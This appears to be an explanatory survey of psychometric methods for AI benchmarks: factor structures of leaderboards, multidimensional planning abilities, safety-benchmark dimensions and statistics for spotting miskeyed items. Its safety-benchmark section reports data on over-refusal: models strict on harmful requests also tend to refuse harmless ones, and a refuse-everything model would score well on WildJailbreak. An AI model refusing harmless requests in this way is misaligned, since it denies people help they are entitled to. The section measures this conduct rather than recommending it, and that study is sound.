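*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the six structures on data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The data cover 4,287 submissions up to March 2025 and about 88 million answers. The leaderboard's six benchmarks are IFEval (following precise instructions), MuSR (informal reasoning in several steps), the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

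Together these benchmarks have about 20,700 items, too many to fit at once. Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to the combined set, and repeated this 400 times. They also used each structure to predict held-out answers. The last column gives the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

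| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The RMSEA values come from the latest version of the paper, which corrects a transcription error in an earlier one.

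Independent factors fit worst because items from different benchmarks correlate. They still predict single answers well, since each benchmark's factor can also capture general ability. The correlated bifactor structure fits best but predicts new answers much less well, which suggests it partly fits noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor structure, which predicts well and has the second-best fit.

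The prediction scores are weaker evidence than they look. The second-order structure is a special case of correlated factors, and the two have almost the same CFI, yet their prediction scores are 0.94 and 0.73. The gap may come from how the factor scores were estimated rather than from the structure of the abilities.

"Preferred" also means only the best of the six structures tested. Every structure except independent factors meets the usual RMSEA limit, but none of the six reaches a CFI of 0.95. Under the bifactor structure, the typical gap between observed and implied correlations was 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.08. Hardy and colleagues argue that researchers set these limits using studies with 200 to 500 respondents and fewer than 30 items, so small errors can look serious in a table of this size.

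In the checks on pairs of items, however, some pairs remained linked in ways that the factors could not explain, even under the best-fitting structures. These unexplained links make the scores less precise than they seem, as happens when a test includes several questions about one reading passage. All six structures generally underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks are linked. The clearest exception was IFEval and MuSR, whose items were less closely linked than the structures implied.

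The bifactor results also indicate how much each benchmark measures beyond general ability. Estimates of the general factor had a reliability of 0.85 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Estimates of the specific factors had reliabilities of 0.68 for IFEval and 0.62 for MATH, but only 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. These figures come from small samples of items and would be higher for complete benchmarks. Still, a high GPQA score is much better evidence of general ability than of a separate ability in graduate-level science.

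The analysis may exaggerate the general factor for two reasons. In human testing, bifactor models are known to overstate this factor by attributing correlations between items to it when they have other causes, and nobody has established whether the same happens with language models. Many submissions are also modified copies of a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,287 independent cases.

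### Benchmarks made of random questions

A seven-factor structure is more flexible than a one-factor structure, so it should fit better even if its groups of questions are meaningless. To measure this effect, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the benchmark labels, so that each made-up benchmark had as many questions as a real one but drew them at random from all six. They then fitted the structures again.

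With random labels, the flexible structures still fitted nearly as well. The CFI of the bifactor structure fell from 0.84 to 0.80, compared with 0.76 for a single factor, so it kept a little under half of its advantage. The CFI of the correlated bifactor structure fell only from 0.89 to 0.87, which is still higher than that of the plain bifactor structure with the correct labels.

The benchmark labels contain some information, since every structure that used them fitted worse after the shuffle. But a bifactor model's good fit to a leaderboard is weak evidence that each benchmark measures a separate ability. Some of the remaining correlations are between items from different benchmarks, which a factor for a random mixture of items can capture but a factor confined to GPQA can't. These correlations could come from a shared answer format, or from a skill such as arithmetic that several benchmarks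 require. We therefore can't assume that questions belong together because they come from the same benchmark.

### Several abilities behind one answer

Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) gives each AI model several abilities and predicts each answer from all of them. In the compensatory version, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another:

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

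Each item has its own discriminations a₁ and a₂, and d sets its overall difficulty. A bifactor model for right-or-wrong answers is a special case, in which θ₁ is the general ability and θ₂ is the ability specific to the item's benchmark. In the noncompensatory version, the AI model needs every ability at once, so the chances multiply:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

On an item with both discriminations equal to 1 and all difficulties equal to 0, an AI model with abilities 1 and 1 passes 88% of the time under the compensatory version and 53% under the noncompensatory one. An AI model with abilities 4 and −2 also passes 88% of the time under the compensatory version, but only 12% under the noncompensatory one.

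*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both versions to study planning. Its test, ACPBench-Hard, has 1,040 questions of eight kinds about the actions and states in simple simulated worlds. The researchers gave it to 11 openly available language models. The models answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or with files for working notes.

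They concluded that planning involves two abilities. "Operational reasoning" is working out which actions are possible now and what each would change. "Structural enumeration" is working out which situations could ever arise and which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. Larger language models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. In a regression, the logarithm of model size had an effect of +4.34 on operational reasoning and +0.07 on structural enumeration. Step-by-step reasoning had effects of +1.81 and −0.39, respectively.

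The statistical case for two abilities is less secure than it appears. Huang and colleagues compared statistical models using AIC and BIC, which both weigh fit against the number of parameters, and the noncompensatory model with two abilities did best on both. But the published BIC values imply a sample size of nine, although 11 language models took the test under up to three conditions. With any larger sample size, a model with a single ability would have the better BIC.

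The compensatory model was also a weak comparison, because it gave both abilities the same weight on every item. Only the sum of the two abilities affected its predictions, so it could describe nothing that a model with one ability couldn't. A compensatory model with different weights for different items might have fitted well, so this model's failure isn't evidence that strength in one kind of planning can't make up for weakness in the other.

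Better evidence comes from prediction and experiment. The noncompensatory model with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for one ability. Huang and colleagues also gave a language model a complete list of reachable states. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 57% to 70%. Its estimated structural ability also rose, with no clear change in its operational ability. But its accuracy barely changed on questions about facts that every plan must pass through (54% to 52%).

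The form of the question also mattered. On one structural task, language models scored 3% when they had to produce an answer and about 66% when they could choose from four options. Changing an open question to multiple choice may therefore change which ability it measures. The largest language model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether today's leading systems have the same weakness.

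Analysts can also decide beforehand which abilities each question requires. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematics, with 35 abilities ranging from areas of knowledge to kinds of reasoning. A language model assigned abilities to each question, and experts checked a sample of the assignments. The resulting profiles of 41 language models predicted their answers to unseen questions well. On the prediction scale used for the leaderboard above, the predictions scored 0.80 to 0.89 for questions from the same benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 for questions from a different one.

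These results don't establish 35 separate abilities. If the language models differed only in general mathematical ability, all 35 estimates would still correlate with accuracy and agree across benchmarks. The decisive test would be to compare this statistical model with one that has a single ability and equally detailed item parameters. The sample of 41 language models is also small for estimating 35 abilities, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing.

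### Safety benchmarks

Models with more general ability tend to score higher on all capability benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as covering different kinds of harm rather than one shared competence, so there is less reason to expect a model that scores well on one to score well on the others.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested how far eight safety benchmarks agree, using 134 language models with complete results on all eight. It first estimated each language model's ability on each benchmark with a 2PL model, then applied factor analysis to the eight sets of abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fit very poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97.

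The largest of the three factors is how strictly a language model refuses requests. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious, and its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. Language models that refused harmful requests more often therefore also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

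Another factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The last factor, which the study calls contextual harm, had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness and is the least certain. The same study also fitted MIRT models directly to 5,055 items. Adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for held-out language models, adding a third improved them by about half as much as the second had, and adding a fourth helped little. The model with two abilities had the best BIC. The data are strong evidence against a single safety ability, but they aren't enough to tell whether there are two or three.

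*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, applies MIRT to the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. Without using any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, the method found two main abilities, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. Repeating the analysis from scratch produced the same two abilities.

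Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but some did not. BBQ tests whether language models rely on social stereotypes, for example in a question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A low score may therefore mean that a language model mixed up the people in a question rather than that it was biased.

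Other benchmarks contain groups of items that differ in how closely they relate to the same ability. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful requests, which a language model should refuse, and 250 harmless ones, which it should answer. The harmful requests are more closely related to the safety ability. The harmless ones are more closely related to general reasoning, possibly because a model has to understand a request well to see that it only looks dangerous. The total score mostly reflects the harmful requests. If every request counts equally, a model that refused everything would score 89%. In HarmBench, the questions about reproducing copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, are much less related to safety than the rest.

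Harmless requests fall at the opposite end of the refusal factor in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, but lean towards general reasoning in *BenchMIRT*. This may partly be because the first study had no reasoning benchmarks, so it could not have found a separate reasoning factor. Ai2 accepts that a different mix of tests could produce other abilities. All its language models date from March 2025 or earlier.

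### When one score is enough

An average score represents general ability better when it covers more specific abilities. Suppose a leaderboard follows a bifactor structure with six benchmarks of 100 items each, and every item has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.4 on its benchmark's factor. If the answers are treated as continuous, general ability accounts for 93% of the variance in the average of all 600 items, but only 69% in the average of a single benchmark. Nearly all the remaining variance in the single-benchmark average comes from that benchmark's specific ability.

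In the overall average, the six specific abilities partly cancel out, while the general one adds up. A single number is therefore a fair approximation for comparing AI models overall when a general factor dominates and all the questions depend on it in the same direction, even if they don't strictly measure one thing. *BenchMIRT* fits this pattern. It predicted 79% of individual answers correctly, compared with 70% for a method based on each language model's average score. But the average was slightly better for ranking language models on randomly chosen new questions.

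Adding items doesn't help when they depend on the same trait in opposite directions. Suppose half the items reward refusing harmful requests and have a loading of 0.6 on strictness, while the other half reward answering harmless requests and have a loading of −0.6. The loadings add up to zero, so the average contains no information about strictness. For example, if a developer retrains a language model so that it refuses 95% of harmful requests instead of 80%, but answers only 75% of harmless ones instead of 90%, its average stays at 85%.

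Reversing the sign of the scores on harmless requests would make the items correlate positively. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, this raised the average correlation among the three refusal benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. The resulting score measures strictness consistently, but it would reward a language model for refusing harmless requests. Someone who wants a system that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones needs two scores, or an explicit decision about how much of one to give up for the other.

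Capability scores can also hide opposing changes. Hardy and colleagues estimated how training choices related to each ability after adjusting for model size and other differences. Submissions that used a chat template, the message format of instruction-tuned models, did better on the ability specific to IFEval (+1.82) and worse on the one specific to MuSR (−1.03). These are associations in public data, so they don't prove that instruction training harms informal reasoning, but a developer who looked only at the average of the two benchmarks would have no reason to investigate whether it does.

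In the planning study, step-by-step reasoning was likewise associated with higher operational ability and slightly lower structural ability. A higher total score on such a test therefore doesn't mean every kind of planning has improved. A developer can check by comparing scores for each group of questions before and after a change. The random-label experiment suggests that benchmark names alone aren't enough to define these groups, so the comparison should also include groups based on answer format, required skills and unexplained links between questions.

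## Which statistics single out a question that does not fit?

A benchmark can also contain single questions that do not fit with any of the others. Analysts look for them by calculating a statistic for each question from the response matrix and inspecting the questions with the worst values. The statistics mostly agree on clear cases but differ on the rest, because some compare a question with the score on the remaining questions, some with each of the other questions, and some with the curve of a fitted IRT model.

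An example with six models and five items is small enough to check by hand. Model 1 is the weakest and Model 6 the strongest.

| Item | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Items A to D get steadily harder, and no model passes one of them after failing an easier one. Item E has a wrong answer key. The three weakest models give the key's wrong answer and get the mark, while the three strongest answer correctly and do not.

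### Item–rest correlation

The rest score R of an item is the number of other items a model passed. The item–rest correlation is the ordinary correlation between success on the item, X, and that score:

r = Cov(X, R) / (SD(X) × SD(R))

For item E, the six rest scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Their covariance with the item scores is −0.67. The standard deviations are 0.50 for the item scores and 1.49 for the rest scores, so the correlation is r = −0.89.

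An analyst who correlated E with the total on all five items would get −0.78 instead. The total contains the item itself, so its covariance with the item is larger by the item's own variance:

Cov(X, total) = Cov(X, R) + Var(X)

A variance is never negative, so this always makes a bad item look better than it is. The effect shrinks as the test gets longer, so although Truong and colleagues include the item in the total, it makes little difference on the 997 questions they analysed from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Faulty items can make one another look better in the same way. If the example had a second miskeyed item with the same answers as E, each would be part of the other's rest score, and E's item–rest correlation would again be −0.78.

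A low correlation between an item and the sum of the others suggests a misfit only if the items share one dominant ability and success rises with it. Even then, very easy and very hard items can't have high correlations. Item A fits B, C and D perfectly, but its correlation with their sum is only 0.53 because five of the six models pass it. A fixed threshold would therefore flag too many very easy and very hard items.

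The correlation can also be positive when a fault affects only the best models. Suppose the results on an item, from the weakest model to the strongest, are 001110, so that success rises with ability until the strongest model fails. The item's correlation with the score on A to D is +0.45. This pattern could arise because the answer key is wrong and only the best model solved a hard problem correctly, or because that model made a single careless mistake.

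### Comparing items in pairs

An item that belongs to the test should also correlate positively with each of the other items. The usual correlation between two right-or-wrong items, called phi (φ), depends on how difficult each one is. Items A and D both fit perfectly but have a φ of only 0.32, because one is easy and the other is hard.

The **mean tetrachoric correlation**, which uses the same threshold correlations as factor analysis, is meant to remove this dependence. If the quantities behind two items, Zⱼ and Zₖ, are normally distributed and have thresholds τⱼ and τₖ, the tetrachoric correlation is the value of ρ that satisfies

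P(Zⱼ > τⱼ and Zₖ > τₖ) = share of models that pass both

The analyst calculates ρ for every pair that includes the item and takes the average.

When one cell of a pair's two-by-two table is empty, the estimated correlation goes to its limit. In the example, no model passes D and fails A, so their estimate is +1, and E's correlations are all −1 for the same reason. Software usually avoids this by adding a small count, but the result then depends on how much it adds and to which cells. For A and E, under a common approximation, adding 0.5 to the empty cell gives −0.41, and adding 0.5 to each of the four cells gives −0.51. Empty cells are common with a few dozen models and very easy or very hard items.

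Truong and colleagues also list objections from psychometrics that analysts rarely test whether the underlying quantities are normally distributed and that a high average correlation can conceal a second ability. For example, an item that correlates at 0.8 with half the test and at 0 with the other half has the same average as one that correlates at 0.4 with every item.

**Scalability coefficients** deal with difficulty in another way. In the 1940s the psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed dividing the covariance of two items by the largest covariance that their success rates permit:

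Hⱼₖ = (Pⱼₖ − PⱼPₖ) / (min(Pⱼ, Pₖ) − PⱼPₖ)

Pⱼ and Pₖ are the shares of models that pass each item, and Pⱼₖ is the share that passes both. For A and D, the covariance and its maximum are both 0.056, so H is 1 despite their low φ. For E and A, the covariance is −0.083 and its maximum is +0.083, so H is −1. An item's overall H is the sum of its covariances with the other items divided by the sum of their maximums, which gives −1 for E and 0.25 for C.

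Robert Mokken based a method of test construction on these coefficients in 1971. The customary minimum for an item is 0.3. Item C would fall below that, but only because E is on the same test. Without E, the coefficients of A, B, C and D are all 1.

A related statistic measures whether an item's covariances with the others are larger than chance would produce. With M models,

Zⱼ = √(M − 1) × Σ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) / √(Σ Var(Xⱼ) Var(Xₖ))

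where both sums run over the other items. E has a Z of −3.27. (Truong and colleagues' printed formula has the number of questions in place of M. On most benchmarks this makes Z too large but leaves the ranking of the items unchanged.) Four times as many models with the same pattern of answers would roughly double Z and leave H where it was, so Z measures the strength of the evidence and H the strength of the association. H is unstable when an easy item meets a hard one, because the maximum in its denominator is then close to zero.

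### Signed isotonic R²

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose a pairwise statistic that assumes only that success on one item should rise with success on another. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function f that predicts item k from item j with the smallest squared error. The statistic is the share of variance that f explains, with a sign for the direction of the association:

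sign × [1 − Σ(xₖ − f(xⱼ))² / Σ(xₖ − x̄ₖ)²]

The sign comes from Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. An item's overall value is its average across the other items.

The method has an advantage when items carry partial credit. Suppose four models score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a programming task, and only the model that scored 3 passes a second item. A straight line explains 60% of the variance in the second item, while a step function explains all of it.

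When items are scored right or wrong, the predictor has only two values, so f consists of two success rates with no curve to find, and the statistic reduces to φ² with the sign of φ. E's values with A, B, C and D are −0.2, −0.5, −1 and −0.5, which average −0.55. On right-or-wrong benchmarks, the statistic differs from an average correlation only because it squares each correlation and keeps its sign. Nonlinear relationships between items, which Hardy and colleagues partly credit for the statistic's good results, therefore can't explain its performance on these benchmarks.

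Squaring gives strong associations more weight, which isn't always desirable. An item that correlates at 0.6 with half of the test and at −0.4 with the other half averages 0.10 on the signed squares. An item that correlates at 0.1 with everything averages only 0.01, so the second item looks more suspicious, even though the first correlates negatively with half of the test. Like φ, the squares also depend on difficulty.

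The definition in the paper's appendix is better for implementing the method than the one in the main text, which allows f only to rise. For a reversed item, the best rising function is a flat line that explains nothing, so E would be 0, the same as for an item unrelated to the rest. The appendix fits both a rising and a falling function and keeps the better one, which gives the reversed item an E of −0.55.

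These pairwise statistics require a lot of computation on large benchmarks, since 12,000 items form about 72 million pairs. Hardy and colleagues suggest comparing each item with a fixed number of others, which could be chosen at random.

### Change in reliability

In classical test theory, the reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from true scores rather than error. Cronbach's alpha estimates it from a single administration of k items:

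α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ Var(Xⱼ) / Var(total))

If the items correlate positively, the variance of the total score is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha is high. An item that correlates negatively with the others lowers alpha. In the example, alpha is 0.06 for all five items and 0.83 without E. Removing any other item instead makes alpha negative.

The table gives the statistics so far for all five items. Each value for A to D includes the comparison with E.

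| Statistic | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item–rest correlation | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.89 |
| Mean tetrachoric correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Scalability H | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| Scalability Z | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −3.27 |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.55 |
| Alpha without the item | −0.56 | −1.10 | −0.67 | −0.63 | 0.83 |

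E stands out in every row. C has the lowest value among the sound items on four of the six statistics, because its answers are the exact opposite of E's. With E removed, C has the highest item–rest correlation of the four, at 0.78. It therefore makes sense to work in rounds, as Hardy and colleagues recommend, by inspecting the most suspicious items, correcting or removing the faulty ones, and recalculating.

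Removing one item from a long test barely changes alpha. If 1,000 items have an average correlation of 0.1, alpha is 0.991, and removing an item unrelated to all the others raises it by about 0.00001. We can still rank items by these changes, but the size of a change means little. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure one ability, since a long test of two abilities can also have a high alpha.

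### Discrimination, infit and outfit

An analyst who has fitted a 2PL can look for items whose discrimination, a, is close to zero or negative. Discrimination gives much the same information as a factor loading. For an item with a loading of λ on the single factor, a is approximately 1.7λ/√(1 − λ²), so a loading of 0.7 corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.7.

In the example, the 2PL has no finite estimate of discrimination (a) for C or E. The three strongest models all pass C and the others all fail it, so a steeper curve always fits better. E's discrimination falls towards minus infinity in the same way. Analysts prevent this with limits on a or with a prior distribution that favours moderate values. Some also restrict a to positive values, but then E's estimate is close to zero and the analyst can't distinguish E from a sound question about an unrelated skill.

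Discrimination summarizes the whole curve with a single slope, so an item whose pass rate rises and then falls with capability can have a moderate positive value. Discrimination is also imprecise when few models pass an item or few fail it.

Infit and outfit measure how surprising the answers are under a fitted IRT model, usually the Rasch model. If P is the predicted chance of success and x is the answer, then

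outfit = average of (x − P)² / [P(1 − P)]

infit = Σ(x − P)² / Σ P(1 − P)

Outfit and infit both have an expected value of about 1. Suppose the six models have abilities of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and items C and E both have difficulty 0. E has an outfit of 6.1 and an infit of 4.2, both far above 1. C has an outfit of 0.3 and an infit of 0.4, because its answers are more orderly than the Rasch model predicts. An analyst who flags every departure from 1 would flag C as well as E.

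Outfit is very sensitive to single surprising answers. If one of 60 models has an ability four units above an item's difficulty and still fails the item, that answer alone adds 0.9 to the item's outfit. Infit gives such answers less weight and depends mainly on models whose ability is close to the item's difficulty. Both statistics square the errors, so neither shows the direction of the errors. If the same six models answered by tossing a coin, outfit would also be about 3.

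A more flexible IRT model can hide the problem. If a 2PL model allows negative discrimination, it fits E with a falling curve that matches the answers, and the residuals look normal. This may be one reason infit and outfit, computed from 2PL and 3PL fits, ranked in the lower half when Hardy and colleagues compared more than a hundred statistics.

### Forcing the ceiling to one or zero

A wrong key should lower an item's ceiling d in the 4PL, because the strongest models will rarely give the answer in the key. Land and Bikel used this to find wrong keys. In most of their items, a model picks the best of two or more replies to a request, and its choice is marked correct if it matches the benchmark's label.

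They first estimate abilities using only items on which success correlates above 0.2 with each model's accuracy on the other items in the same subset of a benchmark. This leaves 16,300 items. The cutoff excludes 97% of the items that the method later finds to have falling curves, which keeps most of the wrong answer keys from influencing the abilities. They then fit a deliberately rigid IRT model to the remaining items, in which all items in a subset share one discrimination, the floor is the rate of blind guessing, and the ceiling is 1.

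Land and Bikel then hold the abilities fixed and return to all 19,164 usable items, including the excluded ones. They fit each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and let the floor, difficulty and discrimination take their best values each time. Discrimination has to be positive. With the ceiling at 1, the curve rises from the floor towards certain success:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

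With the ceiling at 0, the same formula becomes a falling curve. It starts at c for the weakest models and drops to zero for the strongest:

P = c × [1 − σ(a(θ − b))]

The last step is to compare how well the two curves explain the answers. The log-likelihood ℓ is the average, over models, of the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual answer. It is 0 for perfect prediction and −0.69 for a coin toss. The indicator is

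Δℓ = ℓ(ceiling 0) − ℓ(ceiling 1)

A positive value means that the falling curve fits better.

The table applies this to E, to a hard item that only the strongest model passes, and to the item that only the strongest model and the weakest two fail. It uses equally spaced abilities with a standard deviation of 1 and Land and Bikel's limits on the parameters.

| Item | Answers | ℓ with ceiling 1 | ℓ with ceiling 0 | Δℓ |
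|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item | 000001 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Item E, miskeyed | 111000 | −0.69 | 0.00 | +0.69 |
| Strongest model fails | 001110 | −0.65 | −0.56 | +0.09 |

The hard item has the lowest success rate of the three, but its one success comes from the best model. A curve that rises only at high capability fits this almost perfectly, while a falling curve can do no better than a flat line at one sixth. For E, a falling curve fits better than a rising one. Comparing the two fits can therefore distinguish a hard question from a miskeyed one, even when the hard question has fewer correct answers, because difficulty shifts the curve to the right while a wrong key makes it slope downwards.

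The item with answers 001110 had a good item–rest correlation (+0.45), but its Δℓ is slightly positive because Δℓ gives more weight to the strongest models' answers. With only six models, this result depends on a single answer, so many more strong models would be needed to draw any conclusion from it.

Estimating the ceiling directly works less well than forcing it to each extreme, which avoids two problems. First, Land and Bikel found 12,357 items with an estimated ceiling above 0.999 and 151 with one below 0.001, so the estimate hardly ranks the items within either group. Second, the fitting procedure can stop at a poor solution. For one mislabelled item it gave a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, but it reached the falling curve from a different starting point.

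In a typical positive case, the benchmark labels a JavaScript function as the better reply even though a coding mistake makes it return only one of the two counts it should. The other reply returns both. The question's Δℓ is 0.385 per model, which adds up to a log-likelihood difference of about 44 across 114 models. That sum overstates the evidence because related models tend to give the same answers.

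A question that is too hard for every model in the group gets a value close to zero if the models guess, since a flat line fits the answers under either ceiling. A more serious weakness is that success can fall with ability even when the key is correct, if weak models guess and strong models tend to choose the same plausible wrong option. Six of the 165 items from GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of the GPQA science benchmark, had a positive Δℓ, and Land and Bikel suspect this is why. But they assumed that the GPQA keys were right and did not check those six items with experts.

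### Following an item along a series of models

The statistics above usually rely on one answer from each of many models. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, instead collect many answers from a few models. Their method, BSDProbe, ranks six models by their accuracy on a benchmark and asks each model every question 20 times. Each question then has six success rates, which should rise from the weakest model to the strongest.

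In one of their questions, from GSM8K, Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8:00 AM until 11:00 PM. The correct answer is 1,800, but the answer key lists 360 because its solution counts only the three hours to 11:00 AM. The six Qwen3 models, from weakest to strongest, had 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 out of 20 answers marked correct.

BSDProbe measures how badly such a series violates the expected order. It first finds the non-decreasing series that fits best, by averaging neighbouring values wherever the success rate falls. For the stapling question this merges all six models into a flat line at 28 correct answers out of 120, or 23%. The test statistic D is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the observed rates and the fitted ones:

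D = 2 × [ℓ(observed rates) − ℓ(non-decreasing rates)]

Here ℓ is summed over all 120 answers, and D is 81.1. To judge whether a value of D is unusual, Hu and colleagues simulated 200,000 sets of answers from each of 217 non-decreasing series. They flag a question if a D at least as large occurs in no more than 5% of simulations, even under the series most favourable to that question. For the stapling question, that share is about 0.0005%, the smallest the simulation can give.

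Item E shows why the repetition helps. With one answer per model, its D is 8.3. The chance that six coin tosses produce the pattern 111000 is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. That is below 5%, but a benchmark with 1,000 coin-toss items would contain about 16 such patterns.

The method also describes where on the series an item separates the models. The scale runs from 0 for the weakest model to 1 for the strongest. The boundary position is the point where the fitted success rate has made half of its total rise, and the boundary width is the distance over which it goes from 25% to 75% of that rise. Item C has a position of 0.5 and a width of 0.1. Item E has no boundary because its fitted success rate is flat.

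Hu and colleagues tested six benchmarks with the Qwen3 series, the older Qwen2.5 series and a mixed group of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. PopQA and TriviaQA are sets of short factual questions. The table gives the share of items flagged.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
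| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| TriviaQA | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |

These figures depend on which models are tested, so they are not error rates. GSM8K's share is seven times as high with the mixed group as with Qwen2.5, although the questions are the same. BSDProbe also requires more than IRT does. It requires each model's own success rate to be at least as high as that of the model below it, whereas an IRT probability can describe the share of similarly able models that pass. A sound question may therefore be flagged if two models of similar strength each repeat one answer 20 times and only one of them is right.

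This probably accounts for many of the flags on GPQA. The two weakest Qwen3 models score 29.0% and 29.7% on it, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there is little reason to expect one to beat the other on any particular question. At the other end of the table, the shares of 3.8% and 4.3% are below 5%, the largest share of sound items that the test can flag.

Hu and colleagues found real defects among the flagged items and describe six, one from each benchmark. An MMLU question about fallacies offers both "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", two names for the same fallacy, but only the first is scored as correct. Two Qwen3 models chose the accepted name all 20 times, while two others always chose the rejected one. In the MATH example, the benchmark's solution was correct, but the researchers' software had extracted the wrong number from it. These examples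 illustrate what the method can find, but they don't show how often a flag is correct.

Which items are flagged depends more on the choice of models than on the number of answers per model. In the Qwen3 series, using 15 answers per model instead of 20 left the decision unchanged for 90% to 98% of items, depending on the benchmark. With only three of the six models, agreement fell as low as 66%, even though the three always included the weakest and the strongest.

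### Items that every model passes or fails

None of these statistics can assess an item that all models pass or all models fail. Its variance is zero, so the correlations and scalability coefficients become zero divided by zero. An IRT model can't estimate its discrimination, and BSDProbe detects no reversal in a flat series. A question with a wrong answer key therefore looks the same as an easy one if every model gives the keyed answer.

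Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, because every model except the six built only to score replies gave the same answer. On 27 of these items, that answer contradicted the benchmark. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged 22 labels wrong and the other five matters of taste. In one item, the user requested a working sorting program, but the benchmark marked a one-sentence description with no code as the better reply. Items that every model fails deserve separate inspection, whatever statistic the analyst uses for the rest.

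On GSM8K, Truong and colleagues found that tetrachoric correlation, scalability and item–total correlation each missed some of the questions that human reviewers had rejected, and the missed questions differed between statistics. They combined the three by converting each question's rank on each statistic to a normal score and averaging the results. They also tried simple votes. Flagging a question when at least one statistic flagged it caught more of the invalid questions, while requiring all three gave a shorter list with a higher share of invalid questions.

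| Statistic | Pattern it detects | Data it needs | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item–rest correlation | Success unrelated or opposed to the score on the other items | One answer per model and item | Faults that affect only the strongest models; low values for sound items that are very easy or hard |
| Mean tetrachoric correlation | Weak or negative links with the other items, adjusted for difficulty | Enough models to fill all four cells for most pairs | A second ability hidden by the average; unstable with empty cells |
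| Scalability H and Z | Covariances that are low for the items' difficulties (H) or no larger than chance (Z) | One answer per model and item | H is unstable for pairs of very easy and very hard items; Z grows with the number of models |
| Signed isotonic R² | Weak or reversed links, including curved ones on items with partial credit | One score per model and item, right-or-wrong or graded | Strong positive links can outweigh strong negative ones; depends on difficulty |
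| Change in alpha | Items that lower the consistency of the total | Complete answers to all items | Changes are minute on long tests; alpha can be high with several abilities |
| 2PL discrimination | Flat or falling success curves | Enough models to estimate two parameters per item | Curves that rise and then fall; reversal is invisible if only positive values are allowed |
| Infit and outfit | Answers that are surprising given ability and difficulty | A fitted IRT model, usually Rasch | No direction; a flexible IRT model can absorb the fault; one slip can dominate outfit |
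| Forced-ceiling Δℓ | Success that falls towards zero among the strongest models | Many models with a wide range of ability, and enough sound items to estimate it | Correct keys where strong models share a plausible wrong answer |
| BSDProbe order test | Success rates that fall along an ordered series of models | Repeated answers from a few models in a credible order | Flags sound items when neighbouring models have similar ability or different strengths |

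## How often are flagged questions actually faulty?

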